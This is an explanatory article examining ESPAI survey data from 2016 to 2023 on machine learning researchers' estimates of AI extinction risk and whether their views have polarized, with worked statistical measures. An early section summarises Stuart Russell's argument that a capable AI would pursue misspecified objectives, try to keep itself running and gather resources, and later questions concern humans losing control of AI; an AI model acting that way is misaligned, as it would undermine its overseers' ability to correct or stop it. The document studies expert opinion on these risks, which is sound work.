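# Have machine learning researchers become more polarized about AI extinction risk? What the surveys since 2016 show

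## What did the surveys ask, and whom?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked researchers in machine learning, the field behind almost all current AI, whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. The survey ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time it went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Most of the evidence on whether the field has become polarized about extinction comes from these three waves.

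### Why ask AI researchers?

All three waves included a version of the worry about advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces. An AI system pursues the objective its designers gave it, and that objective may not match human values, which are hard to define. A capable enough system will also try to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. People could then get what they literally asked for and lose things they cared about but forgot to mention.

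*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that some people were concerned about AI risk, while others ignored it or thought it science fiction. To find out how expert opinion was distributed, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Public statements could not show how common each view was, because the people who speak up are rarely typical. After the first ESPAI wave, AI Impacts remarked that it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" by voiced opinion alone. A survey that picks its respondents by a fixed rule avoids part of that problem.

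Researchers may not know how large the risk is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that reports the 2022 and 2023 waves, argues that researchers' familiarity with the technology makes their guesses worth having, but adds that they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting. Accuracy matters less for a study of polarization than for a study of the risk, because a survey can measure how divided a field is even when nobody has good evidence on the question.

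### Who runs the surveys?

AI Impacts is a small research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes, and its founders turned to AI risk when they saw how little research existed on it. The group considers itself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. It has worked from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The group says in its mission statement that understanding the transition to advanced AI "could be the difference between long-term human thriving and catastrophe".

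AI Impacts is not a neutral polling firm, and critics have raised this. But academics worked on all three waves. Researchers at Oxford and Yale helped run the 2016 wave, and Julia Sandkühler, a psychologist at the University of Bonn, is joint first author of the paper on the later two. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported all three. AI Impacts has published the questionnaires and the anonymized answers from 2022 and 2023, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

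### The three waves

The leading machine learning conferences review and publish full papers, much as journals do in other sciences. The 2016 and 2022 waves surveyed researchers who had published at two of them, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the table below, the 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 figures from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), and the 2023 figures from *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023).

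| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 3 May to 28 June | 12 June to 3 August | 11 to 24 October |
| Authors sampled | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Six venues, 2022 |
| Invited | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 working addresses |
| Answered | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Payment | A financial reward | $50 in the final round | $50 |

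The 2022 survey contacted only half of the authors because a different research team was surveying the other half. In 2023 the organizers wrote to everyone they could find and added four venues: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two broad AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Because this change could have made the years hard to compare, Grace and colleagues compared the respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the 2023 total, with the full sample and found very similar opinions.

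AI Impacts offered everyone the $50 because of a small experiment it ran before the main 2023 mailing. It offered money to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention extinction, in the hope of not attracting people with strong views on it. Most of those invited still did not respond, and a later section discusses how that could affect the results.

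"AI researcher" here means anyone who had recently published a paper at one of these venues. That includes famous lab heads and second-year doctoral students, but not engineers at AI companies who do not publish. In 2016 the median respondent had been doing research for six years, and 82% of respondents worked in universities.

### Who saw which question?

Each respondent answered only a random selection of the questions, which kept the median completion time to about 12 minutes in 2016 and 16 in 2023. Respondents also got different wordings of the same question, assigned at random. For example, half of the sample estimated the year by which a machine would reach some ability with a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability that it would do so by a given year. Because of the random assignment, the groups should hold similar views on average, so a gap between their answers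 that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. Survey researchers call this a framing effect.

Some questions got far fewer answers than the headline totals. Nearly everybody was asked about the long-run impact of AI, and Grace and colleagues count 559 answers to that question in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The two questions about extinction in 2022 got only 149 and 162 answers. If half of a random sample of 149 people agree with something, the share in the whole population could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower. With 2,704 people, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Comparisons that rely on the 2022 extinction questions are therefore weak.

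### High-level machine intelligence

Several ESPAI questions concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what society has adopted. HLMI could therefore exist while most people still had jobs.

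ESPAI's definition requires machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which was a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI used the same definition in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which matters because small changes to a definition can affect the answers.

### The questions about catastrophe

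The long-run impact question appeared in all three waves. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expected its overall effect on humanity to be "in the long run". The best outcome was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them came "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad".

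Respondents answer the question with five percentages that add up to 100. Someone hopeful but uneasy might write 30, 35, 15, 12 and 8, in order from the best outcome to the worst. Newspapers would want to report the 8, which is the probability given to the worst outcome.

The answer is not quite a probability of extinction, for two reasons. Extinction is only the example given for the worst outcome, so a respondent could be thinking of a permanent global dictatorship instead. The answer is also conditional on HLMI being developed. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if it does, should answer 10%, although their overall estimate for an HLMI catastrophe is 5% (0.5 × 0.1).

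AI Impacts added two extinction questions in 2022 to find out what people meant by the worst outcome. In the first, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second has the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third question, which repeats the first but adds a time limit of 100 years. None of the three defines "disempowerment" or includes an instruction to assume HLMI. Each respondent who got an extinction question saw only one of them.

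A consistent person could never give the second or third version a higher probability than the first, because extinction through loss of control and extinction within a century are both cases of AI causing extinction. But different people answered each version, so the group results need not follow this rule. The report discusses how far they depart from it alongside the other effects of wording.

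### What does "median 5%" mean?

Reports on these surveys usually give one number for thousands of answers, and it's usually the median. The median is the middle answer when the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are.

Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities for an extremely bad outcome:

0%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50%

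The median is the fifth of the nine answers, 5%. The answers add up to 99, so the mean is 11%. If the most worried researcher moves from 50% to 95%, the mean rises to 16% and the median stays at 5%. A few extreme answers can therefore shift the mean while having little effect on the median. The median would also be 5% if all nine had answered 5%, so readers can't tell from the median alone whether a group agrees.

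A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gave extinction a 5% chance. People often misread it as "5% of researchers expect extinction". In the invented group, nobody thinks extinction more likely than not, four of the nine put it at 10% or higher, and two rule it out. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against the same misreading of the real 2022 data, in which the median for the worst outcome was 5% and nearly half of the respondents gave at least 10%.

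In the long-run impact question, each person's five numbers add up to 100%, so the five means must too, apart from rounding, but the medians need not. AI Impacts reports medians for 2022 of 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 60%. Each median is calculated separately and may come from a different respondent, so the five together do not describe the view of any typical researcher.

### Fresh samples and returning respondents

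ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, which means it asks the same questions of a new sample each time, whereas a panel survey returns to the same people. As the UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* explains, repeated cross-sections can show how a population or a group within it has changed, but not how any individual has.

A panel can reveal changes that repeated cross-sections miss. *Panel Surveys* (Lipps 2021) gives the example of unemployment, where the overall rate can hold steady for years while many people lose jobs and find them. The same can happen with opinion. Suppose half of a field answers 0% in one wave and the other half answers 10%, and by the next wave everyone has switched sides. Two cross-sections would look identical, and only a panel would show that everyone had changed their mind.

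A population's answers can also change without anyone changing their mind, because its members change. This could have happened in machine learning, which has grown quickly. The 2016 organizers wrote to 1,634 authors from two conferences, and six years later a random half of the authors at the same two conferences numbered about 4,271. At most a fifth of the 2021 authors can have been on the 2016 mailing list. If answers differ between waves, ESPAI's main samples cannot show whether researchers changed their minds or newcomers arrived with different views. They can show whether publishing authors' answers are further apart than they used to be, provided that the wording stays the same and the respondents are comparable from wave to wave. For the extinction questions, that comparison is possible only between 2022 and 2023.

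*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an attempt at a panel, which surveys the same people more than once. In 2019 the team wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Only 84 replied, and after exclusions the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Among those 49, the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this 14-year shift to be statistically significant. Panels can also mislead because people who drop out may differ from those who stay, and Lipps notes that taking part in one round can alter how a person answers the next. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed a new sample and, for a matched panel, also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, repeating the questions they had answered before. The 738 respondents in the table belong to the new sample.

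## What would count as polarization, and how can it be measured?

A field can become more polarized in one way and stay the same in others. *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson, 1996) tested the popular belief that Americans were splitting into opposed camps. It found little evidence of this over two decades, except in attitudes to abortion and in the gap between Republicans and Democrats. To define what a split would look like in survey data, the paper distinguished four senses of polarization. Researchers still use all four, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of work on how opinions form and change.

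In each sense, polarization can be a state or a process. As a state, it is how opposed opinions are at one moment, compared with the most opposed they could be. As a process, it is a rise in that opposition over time. If machine learning researchers had been deeply divided about extinction risk in 2016 and no more divided in 2023, the field would have been polarized in 2016 without becoming more polarized since.

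### Four senses of polarization

Dispersion is how far apart the answers lie. Suppose nearly all researchers in 2016 put the chance of extinction between 0% and 10%, and the answers to a later survey were spread evenly from 0% to 60%. Dispersion would have risen, but the field would not have split into groups.

Bimodality means that the answers form two separate peaks with few people between them, as they would if half of the researchers answered about 2% and the other half about 40%. DiMaggio and colleagues distinguish this from dispersion because people in the middle can often mediate between the two sides, and a bimodal population has few of them.

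Constraint is the degree to which people's answers to one question predict their answers to others. It would be high if researchers who feared extinction also expected HLMI soon and wanted more safety research. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every question but picks a side each time by flipping a coin. Opinion on each question would be as divided as possible, but no lasting camps could form, because people who agreed on one question would often disagree on the next. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, define polarization itself as a rise in the correlations between attitudes.

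ESPAI is not well suited to measuring constraint, since each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. The long-run impact question can't be used instead, because giving one outcome a high probability means giving the others lower ones, whatever the respondent believes.

Consolidation is the degree to which a person's group predicts that person's answer. It would be high if most researchers at AI companies answered around 30% and most researchers at universities answered around 5%, or if there were a similar gap between people who study language models and people who study robotics.

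DiMaggio and colleagues would say without qualification that polarization had increased only if it had increased in all four senses. That standard is hard to meet because the senses often diverge in real data. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, found that countries with more dispersed opinion tended to have somewhat less bimodal opinion. The correlation was −0.31 or −0.49, depending on how the study handled uncertainty about each respondent's position. On economic questions, the correlation was positive, at 0.44. *Opinion dynamics* points out that dispersion and bimodality have to agree only when everyone gives the same answer, where both are lowest, and when half the population is at each end of the scale, where both are highest. Most surveys, including those of AI researchers, produce results between these extremes.

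### Sorting and hostility

Consolidation can rise without anyone changing their mind. The political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates this in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an invented electorate of 300 people. The Democrats have 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans have 30 liberals and 70 conservatives, and 100 moderates belong to neither party. If the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans swap parties, every Democrat is liberal and every Republican is conservative, but the electorate still has 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives.

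Fiorina calls this sorting, and he thinks it describes what happened in the United States. *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024) shows that the shares of Americans who call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative have barely changed in half a century. Over much of that time, the Democrats went from equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, in 1980, to five liberals for every conservative.

Whether sorting counts as polarization depends partly on how the word is defined. Sorting raises consolidation, so it counts under one of the four senses. Fiorina doesn't call it polarization, because the middle has not shrunk and nobody's views have become more extreme. The distinction still matters for AI researchers, because sorting and opinions moving apart are different changes. Researchers could sort by taking jobs where colleagues share their views, by adopting their current colleagues' views,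 or through turnover, as newcomers replace people who leave. A company could end up staffed almost entirely by worried researchers while the distribution of opinion across the field stayed the same.

Polarization can also mean dislike and distrust between groups, which political scientists call affective polarization. They often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 23 points in 1978 to 41 in 2016. It adds that such dislike can grow even while differences over policy shrink.

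Mouw and Sobel (2001), in *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization*, warn against inferring polarization from the conflicts it is supposed to cause. Angry exchanges between well-known AI researchers are therefore poor evidence about the distribution of opinion in the field. We also can't tell from a set of probabilities whether the people who gave them think badly of each other.

### Measuring dispersion

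Political scientists have not settled on one measure of polarization. *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* (Mehlhaff, 2023) reviewed 322 articles and found at least 20 different measures. About 57% of the articles used some kind of distance, usually between groups, and 14% used the variance or a similar measure. Only 3% measured bimodality.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. Ten researchers in each of two fields, A and B, give a probability of extinction:

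Field A: 0%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%

Field B: 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 30%

Both fields have a median and mean of 20%, but most people in Field A hold that estimate and nobody in Field B does.

The usual measure of dispersion is the standard deviation. To calculate it, take each answer's distance from the mean, square the distances, average them, and take the square root:

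standard deviation = √[sum of (answer − mean)² ÷ n]

where n is the number of answers. (Analysts working with samples usually divide by n − 1, which makes little difference with hundreds of answers.) The variance is the same quantity before the square root. On a scale from 0% to 100% the standard deviation can't exceed 50 points, a value it reaches when half of the people answer 0% and half answer 100%.

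Both invented fields have a standard deviation of exactly 10 points. In Field A, two people with extreme views and two with less extreme ones add as much squared distance from the mean as ten moderately distant people do in Field B. Someone who tracked only the median, the mean and the standard deviation would conclude the two fields held the same views.

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers:

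interquartile range = 75th percentile − 25th percentile

The interquartile range is 0 in Field A and 20 points in Field B. Its advantage is that a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Take the nine researchers from the earlier example, who answered 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. If the most worried of them moves from 50% to 95%, the standard deviation nearly doubles, from 15 to 29 points, but the interquartile range stays at 9. For the same reason, the interquartile range can miss a small alarmed minority. If a tenth of the field moved from 30% to 90%, it might not change.

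### One peak or two?

The bimodality coefficient combines two properties of a distribution's shape. Skewness measures lopsidedness, and is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0, and a long tail to the right makes it positive. Kurtosis uses fourth powers in the same way, which makes it very sensitive to far-out answers. It is 3 for the bell-shaped normal distribution. The coefficient is

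bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

When answers form two equal clumps, no answer is much further from the mean than any other, so kurtosis is low and the coefficient is high. Kurtosis can't be lower than skewness² + 1, so the coefficient can't exceed 1. A flat distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so its coefficient is 1 ÷ 1.8 = 5/9, or about 0.56. By convention, analysts treat anything higher as a sign of two peaks.

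The measure works on the invented fields. Field A has a kurtosis of 3.4 and a coefficient of 0.29. Field B has the lowest possible kurtosis, 1, and a coefficient of 1. Statistical software usually applies a correction for small samples. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) set out this correction because several conflicting formulas were in use. With only ten answers, the correction cuts Field B's coefficient to 0.57, barely above the threshold, although no distribution could have clearer peaks.

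DiMaggio and colleagues relied on kurtosis alone, and Mouw and Sobel objected that kurtosis does not indicate bimodality. The bimodality coefficient has part of the same problem, since skewness can produce a high value without a second peak. Pfister and colleagues constructed a set of 100 values with one peak and a long tail, and its coefficient was above the cut-off. A similar set with two obvious peaks had a lower coefficient, because the second peak made the set less skewed. Pfister and colleagues also note that the coefficient has no proper significance test.

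For that reason they suggest using it together with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the data with single-peaked distributions directly. For every value x, the analyst calculates the share of answers at or below x. This gives a curve, F, that climbs from 0 to 1. Every single-peaked distribution G has such a curve too, and the dip is the smallest gap that remains after choosing the best-fitting one. In the notation of *Sparse clusterability*, a paper on detecting clusters in data,

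dip = min over single-peaked G of [max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|]

A larger dip means a worse fit to any single peak. Field A has a dip of 0.05, the smallest possible with ten answers, and Field B has a dip of 0.25, the largest possible with any number of answers. The test compares the dip with the dips of random samples from a single-peaked distribution.

The dip test can miss two groups that disagree on average, because their combined answers may have only one peak. Two equal-sized groups with normally distributed answers produce two peaks only if their means are more than two within-group standard deviations apart. In simulations reported in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the test reliably found the second peak only when the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, even with 31,000 data points. Two peaks also don't always indicate polarization, as Mouw and Sobel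 point out, because the peaks may be very close together. Peaks at 5% and 10%, for example, would not mean that a field is divided into camps.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Median and mean | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Interquartile range | 0 points | 20 points |
| Bimodality coefficient (uncorrected) | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Dip | 0.05 | 0.25 |

### How much does the group explain?

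Measuring consolidation requires information about each respondent's group. The simplest measure is the difference between the group means, but it leaves out how much people disagree within each group. Mehlhaff proposes using the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The total squared distance from the overall mean splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them, so

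share between groups = between-group sum of squares ÷ total sum of squares

The between-group part is calculated by squaring the distance between each group's mean and the overall mean, multiplying by the number of people in the group, and adding up the results. Its share of the total variation is 0% when all groups have the same mean, and 100% when everyone within each group gives the same answer but the groups differ.

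Suppose five researchers in each invented field work at universities and five at companies.

| | University | Company | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field B, mixed | 10, 10, 10, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 30, 30, 30 | 4% |
| Field B, sorted | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 100% |
| Field A, split | 0, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 36% |

In the mixed version of Field B, the university mean is 18% and the company mean is 22%. The between-group sum of squares is 5 × 2² + 5 × 2² = 40, which is 4% of the total of 1,000, so knowing a researcher's employer barely helps in guessing their answer. The mixed version becomes the sorted version if two worried researchers move from universities to companies and two unworried ones move the other way. The between-group share then rises to 100%, while every measure in the previous table stays the same. Field A can also be fairly consolidated,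 even though it has a single peak, so a survey could find that employer helps a good deal in predicting answers in a field that has no separate camps.

The share of variance between groups can also capture polarization that the overall variance misses. Mehlhaff simulated two groups that stayed the same distance apart while the members of each group came to agree more with one another. Most people would say that population had become more polarized. The overall variance fell from 8.3 to 4.3, while the share between groups rose from about 50% to 94%.

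Some of the share is due to chance, because even random groups will differ a little. With one question, the share expected from chance alone is

(number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of answers − 1)

By Mehlhaff's formulas for small samples, chance alone would produce a share of 11% for ten people in two groups, so the 4% in the mixed version of Field B is no evidence of any link. This bias would be serious in a detailed study of employers. If the 149 people who answered the first extinction question in 2022 came from 20 employers, chance alone would produce a share of about 13%. Mehlhaff's adjusted version of the measure removes the bias.

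### Why probabilities are awkward

Most of these tools suit answers that are spread smoothly and roughly symmetrically, which estimates of a small probability are not. People answer in round numbers, so the answers pile up at values such as 0, 5, 10 and 50%. In 2022, the median estimate for the worst outcome was 5% and nearly half of respondents answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have answered between 5% and 10%. The answers are also strongly skewed, because they can't go below zero and a minority of respondents give very high numbers.

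Rounding undermines the dip test. A single-peaked distribution can have a pile of identical answers only at its peak. A pile anywhere else produces a dip of at least half its size, so if 15% of respondents answer exactly 10% and the main peak is somewhere else, the dip is at least 0.075. In a sample of 2,704 people from a smooth single-peaked distribution, the dip would rarely exceed about 0.01 by chance. The test would therefore reject a single peak, but only because people like round numbers. Grouping the answers into broad bands and charting them is less formal but often more informative.

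Skewness can raise the bimodality coefficient even when a distribution has only one peak. The exponential distribution, for example, is highest at zero and falls steadily, much as answers about extinction might if nobody rounded. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so its coefficient is (2² + 1) ÷ 9 = 5/9, exactly the cut-off. A slightly heavier tail would put it over. The nine researchers from the earlier example have a coefficient of 0.84, or 0.60 with the small-sample correction, because one person answered 50%, not because there is a second camp.

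That one person also accounts for 74% of the group's total squared distance from the mean, so the share of variance between employers would depend mostly on where that person worked. Mehlhaff warns that the measure can be sensitive to outliers and to large differences in group size, and surveys of AI researchers are likely to have both.

When answers are close to zero, the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean, so a general increase in worry could look like growing disagreement. If every researcher's estimate doubled, for example, the standard deviation would double too, although the researchers would still disagree by the same ratios.

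A common remedy is to convert probabilities to log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −4.6 at 1%. This spreads out small probabilities, so a nine-point move from 1% to 10% covers 2.4 units, while one from 41% to 50% covers 0.4. This scale seems right for people who think of risk in multiples, since the first move makes catastrophe ten times as likely.

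The choice of scale can reverse a result. Suppose two researchers put the risk of extinction at 1% and 10% in one survey, then at 10% and 30% in the next. The gap between them has grown from 9 to 20 percentage points, but it has shrunk from 2.4 to 1.35 in log-odds. Neither scale is wrong, so a claim that researchers have moved apart is much safer if it holds on both.

Log-odds can't represent an answer of 0%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Dropping those respondents would remove the least worried people, so analysts usually replace 0% with some small number, and their choice of number can affect the results. Two of the nine researchers answered 0%. Replacing their answers with 0.1% gives the group a standard deviation of 2.2 log-odds units, while replacing them with 0.001% gives 4.0. The smaller substitute also puts those two people far below everyone else, which makes them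 look like a second camp.

Even a suitable measure can produce a false trend if the question changes. The American election survey that DiMaggio and colleagues used reworded its abortion question in 1980, and 1,320 people answered both versions that year. Mouw and Sobel calculated that the variance of their answers was 0.98 with the old wording and 1.14 with the new one, a difference of 16%. DiMaggio and colleagues had joined the two versions into one series and found growing polarization on abortion. Mouw and Sobel analyzed the versions separately, using a method that did not treat the four answer categories as equally spaced, and their best-fitting models showed no increase.

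## Did answers spread apart between 2016 and 2023?

The long-run impact question is the best one for detecting a trend, because its wording did not change between 2016 and 2023. The published results show no sign that researchers' probabilities for the worst outcome, "extremely bad", moved further apart over that period. Those probabilities probably moved closer together between 2022 and 2023, while answers to the extinction questions hardly changed.

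### Three waves of the same question

The 2016 medians in the table below come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. The 2016 means and the 2022 figures come from AI Impacts, and the 2023 figures come from the later paper by Grace and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely good" | 27% | 24% | Charted only |
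| Mean for "extremely bad" | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | Not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Gave "extremely bad" 0% | Not reported | 25% | Not reported |

The median answer was 5% in every wave, but the median of a set of round numbers can stay the same while opinion moves. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, so the median would have doubled if slightly more than 2% of the sample had moved from 5% to 10%. In 2023, only 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, and the median was again 5%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, makes a similar point about the two extinction questions in the 2022 survey. Their medians were 5% and 10%, and she suggests that the difference might be an accident because the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between those two answers.

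The means are more informative. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so there was no overall rise. The increase between 2016 and 2022 is less certain than the later fall, because at most 352 people answered in 2016. If the answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, as answers to one of the extinction questions did, the 5-point increase would have a standard error of at least 1.8 points. The increase is probably not due to chance, but the true increase could easily have been 2 points or 8.

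Researchers became less hopeful over the same six years, though less than the medians suggest. The median for "extremely good" halved, but the mean fell by only 3 points. The average respondent gave the two good outcomes a combined 57% in 2016 and 50% in 2022, while the total for the two bad outcomes rose from 23% to 31%. This is a shift towards pessimism across the field, not evidence that two groups moved further apart, which would require some researchers to become more hopeful as others became more worried.

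The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 0% chance would help show whether the group of completely unworried researchers has grown. It was a quarter in 2022, but the published reports on the other two waves don't include it. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, so at most 36% answered 0% for "extremely bad". The share could therefore have risen by as much as 11 points since 2022, or fallen.

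### Is the fall after 2022 real?

The share giving the worst outcome at least 10% fell by 10 points between 2022 and 2023. With 559 answers in the first year and 2,704 in the second, the standard error of that difference is

√[(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559) + (0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704)] ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The fall is more than four times as large, and if opinion had not changed, random sampling would produce a gap this big less than once in 50,000 tries. A 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points. The drop in the mean is also too large to be a sampling accident. Even with a standard deviation of 26 points, its standard error would be about 1.2 points, against a fall of 5.

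Other published figures strongly suggest that the answers also became less dispersed, although it is harder to be sure because nobody has published a standard deviation for this question. In 2022, 25% of respondents answered 0% and 27% answered something between 0% and 10%. The second group contributed at most 2.7 points to the mean of 14%, so the 48% who answered 10% or more must have averaged at least 22%, allowing for rounding. In 2023, 20% of respondents answered at least 5% but less than 10%, which contributed at least 1 point to the mean of 9%. That leaves at most 8 points for the 38% who answered 10% or more, so they averaged at most 21%.

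A smaller part of the sample was therefore worried in 2023, and those who were worried were less so on average. Since the median stayed at 5%, the upper half of the distribution had moved towards the middle. The spread in percentage points almost certainly fell. The spread in log-odds might not have fallen, because it depends on how many people answered 0%, 1% or 2%.

These calculations don't account for differences in who completed the survey. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents (76%) answered the long-run impact question, compared with 97% in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to quit partway through in 2022, the published share for that year was too high and the real fall was smaller.

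### Could the new venues explain it?

Of the 2023 respondents, 42% had published only at the four added venues. If they were much less worried than the rest, the total would have fallen even if opinions in the original population had not changed.

Grace and colleagues state that the two groups had similar opinions, but their published comparison covers only forecasts of timing, not the question about long-run impact. The groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and by about six years for the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues wrote more carefully that opinions were similar "where we checked".

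Authors at the new venues would have to be very different from NeurIPS and ICML authors to explain the whole fall. Suppose that 48% of NeurIPS and ICML authors still gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023. For the overall share to fall to 38%, only 24% of the other authors could have done so. This explanation is even less plausible for the fall in the mean. If the mean for NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 14%, the mean for the others would have had to be about 2%.

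A smaller difference could account for part of the fall. If authors from the new venues were 10 percentage points less likely to answer 10% or more, the share among NeurIPS and ICML authors would have been about 42%. That would still be a fall of 6 points since 2022, about 2.4 times its standard error.

Newcomers to the field could also have changed the answers, but their effect seems to run in the opposite direction. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues found that this share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. More newcomers should therefore have raised the overall share slightly.

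### Extinction questions

The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives standard deviations and interquartile ranges for the extinction questions in both years, which makes it easier to compare their spread. In the table, "AI advances" is the general question and "loss of control" is the narrower one.

| | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
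| AI advances, 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% | 19 points |
| AI advances, 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% | 29 points |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |

Researchers' answers were far apart in both 2022 and 2023, and every measure of spread is almost the same in the two years. A simple check is to compare the standard deviation with its highest possible value. With the 2023 mean of 16.2%, the standard deviation would be highest, at 36.8 points, if 16.2% of people answered 100% and everyone else answered 0%. The actual standard deviation was 23 points, which is 62% of that maximum, compared with 61% in 2022. For the loss of control question, it was 65% of the maximum in 2022 and 66% in 2023.

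However, the 2022 samples are too small to rule out a sizeable change. The mean rose by 0.5 points on the first question (95% confidence interval −3.3 to +4.3) and fell by 1.1 points on the second (−5.6 to +3.4). Shares are even harder to compare. If the share of researchers answering 10% or more on the first question had really fallen by 10 points, as it did on the long-run impact question, a standard significance test on 149 answers from 2022 and 1,321 from 2023 would miss the fall about a third of the time.

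Standard deviations are also uncertain in small samples. With 149 answers, the standard error of the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points if the answers followed a normal distribution, and it is probably larger because they have a long upper tail. A separate camp that made up a tenth of the field would have about 15 members in a sample of this size, but by chance could have as few as 8 or as many as 22.

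Combining the two questions gives a slightly more precise estimate, because different people answered them. The combined change is a fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. That range doesn't include the 5-point fall in the mean for "extremely bad". Only one question therefore shows a clear drop in worry between 2022 and 2023, which makes the drop less convincing as evidence about what researchers believe. The next section discusses why such similar questions gave different results. The difference matters less for polarization, because answers did not spread further apart on either kind of question.

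### Earlier dates, but no more worry

The 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys were the most likely time for the field to split. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers did change their minds about timing. According to Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but had dropped to 2047 by October 2023.

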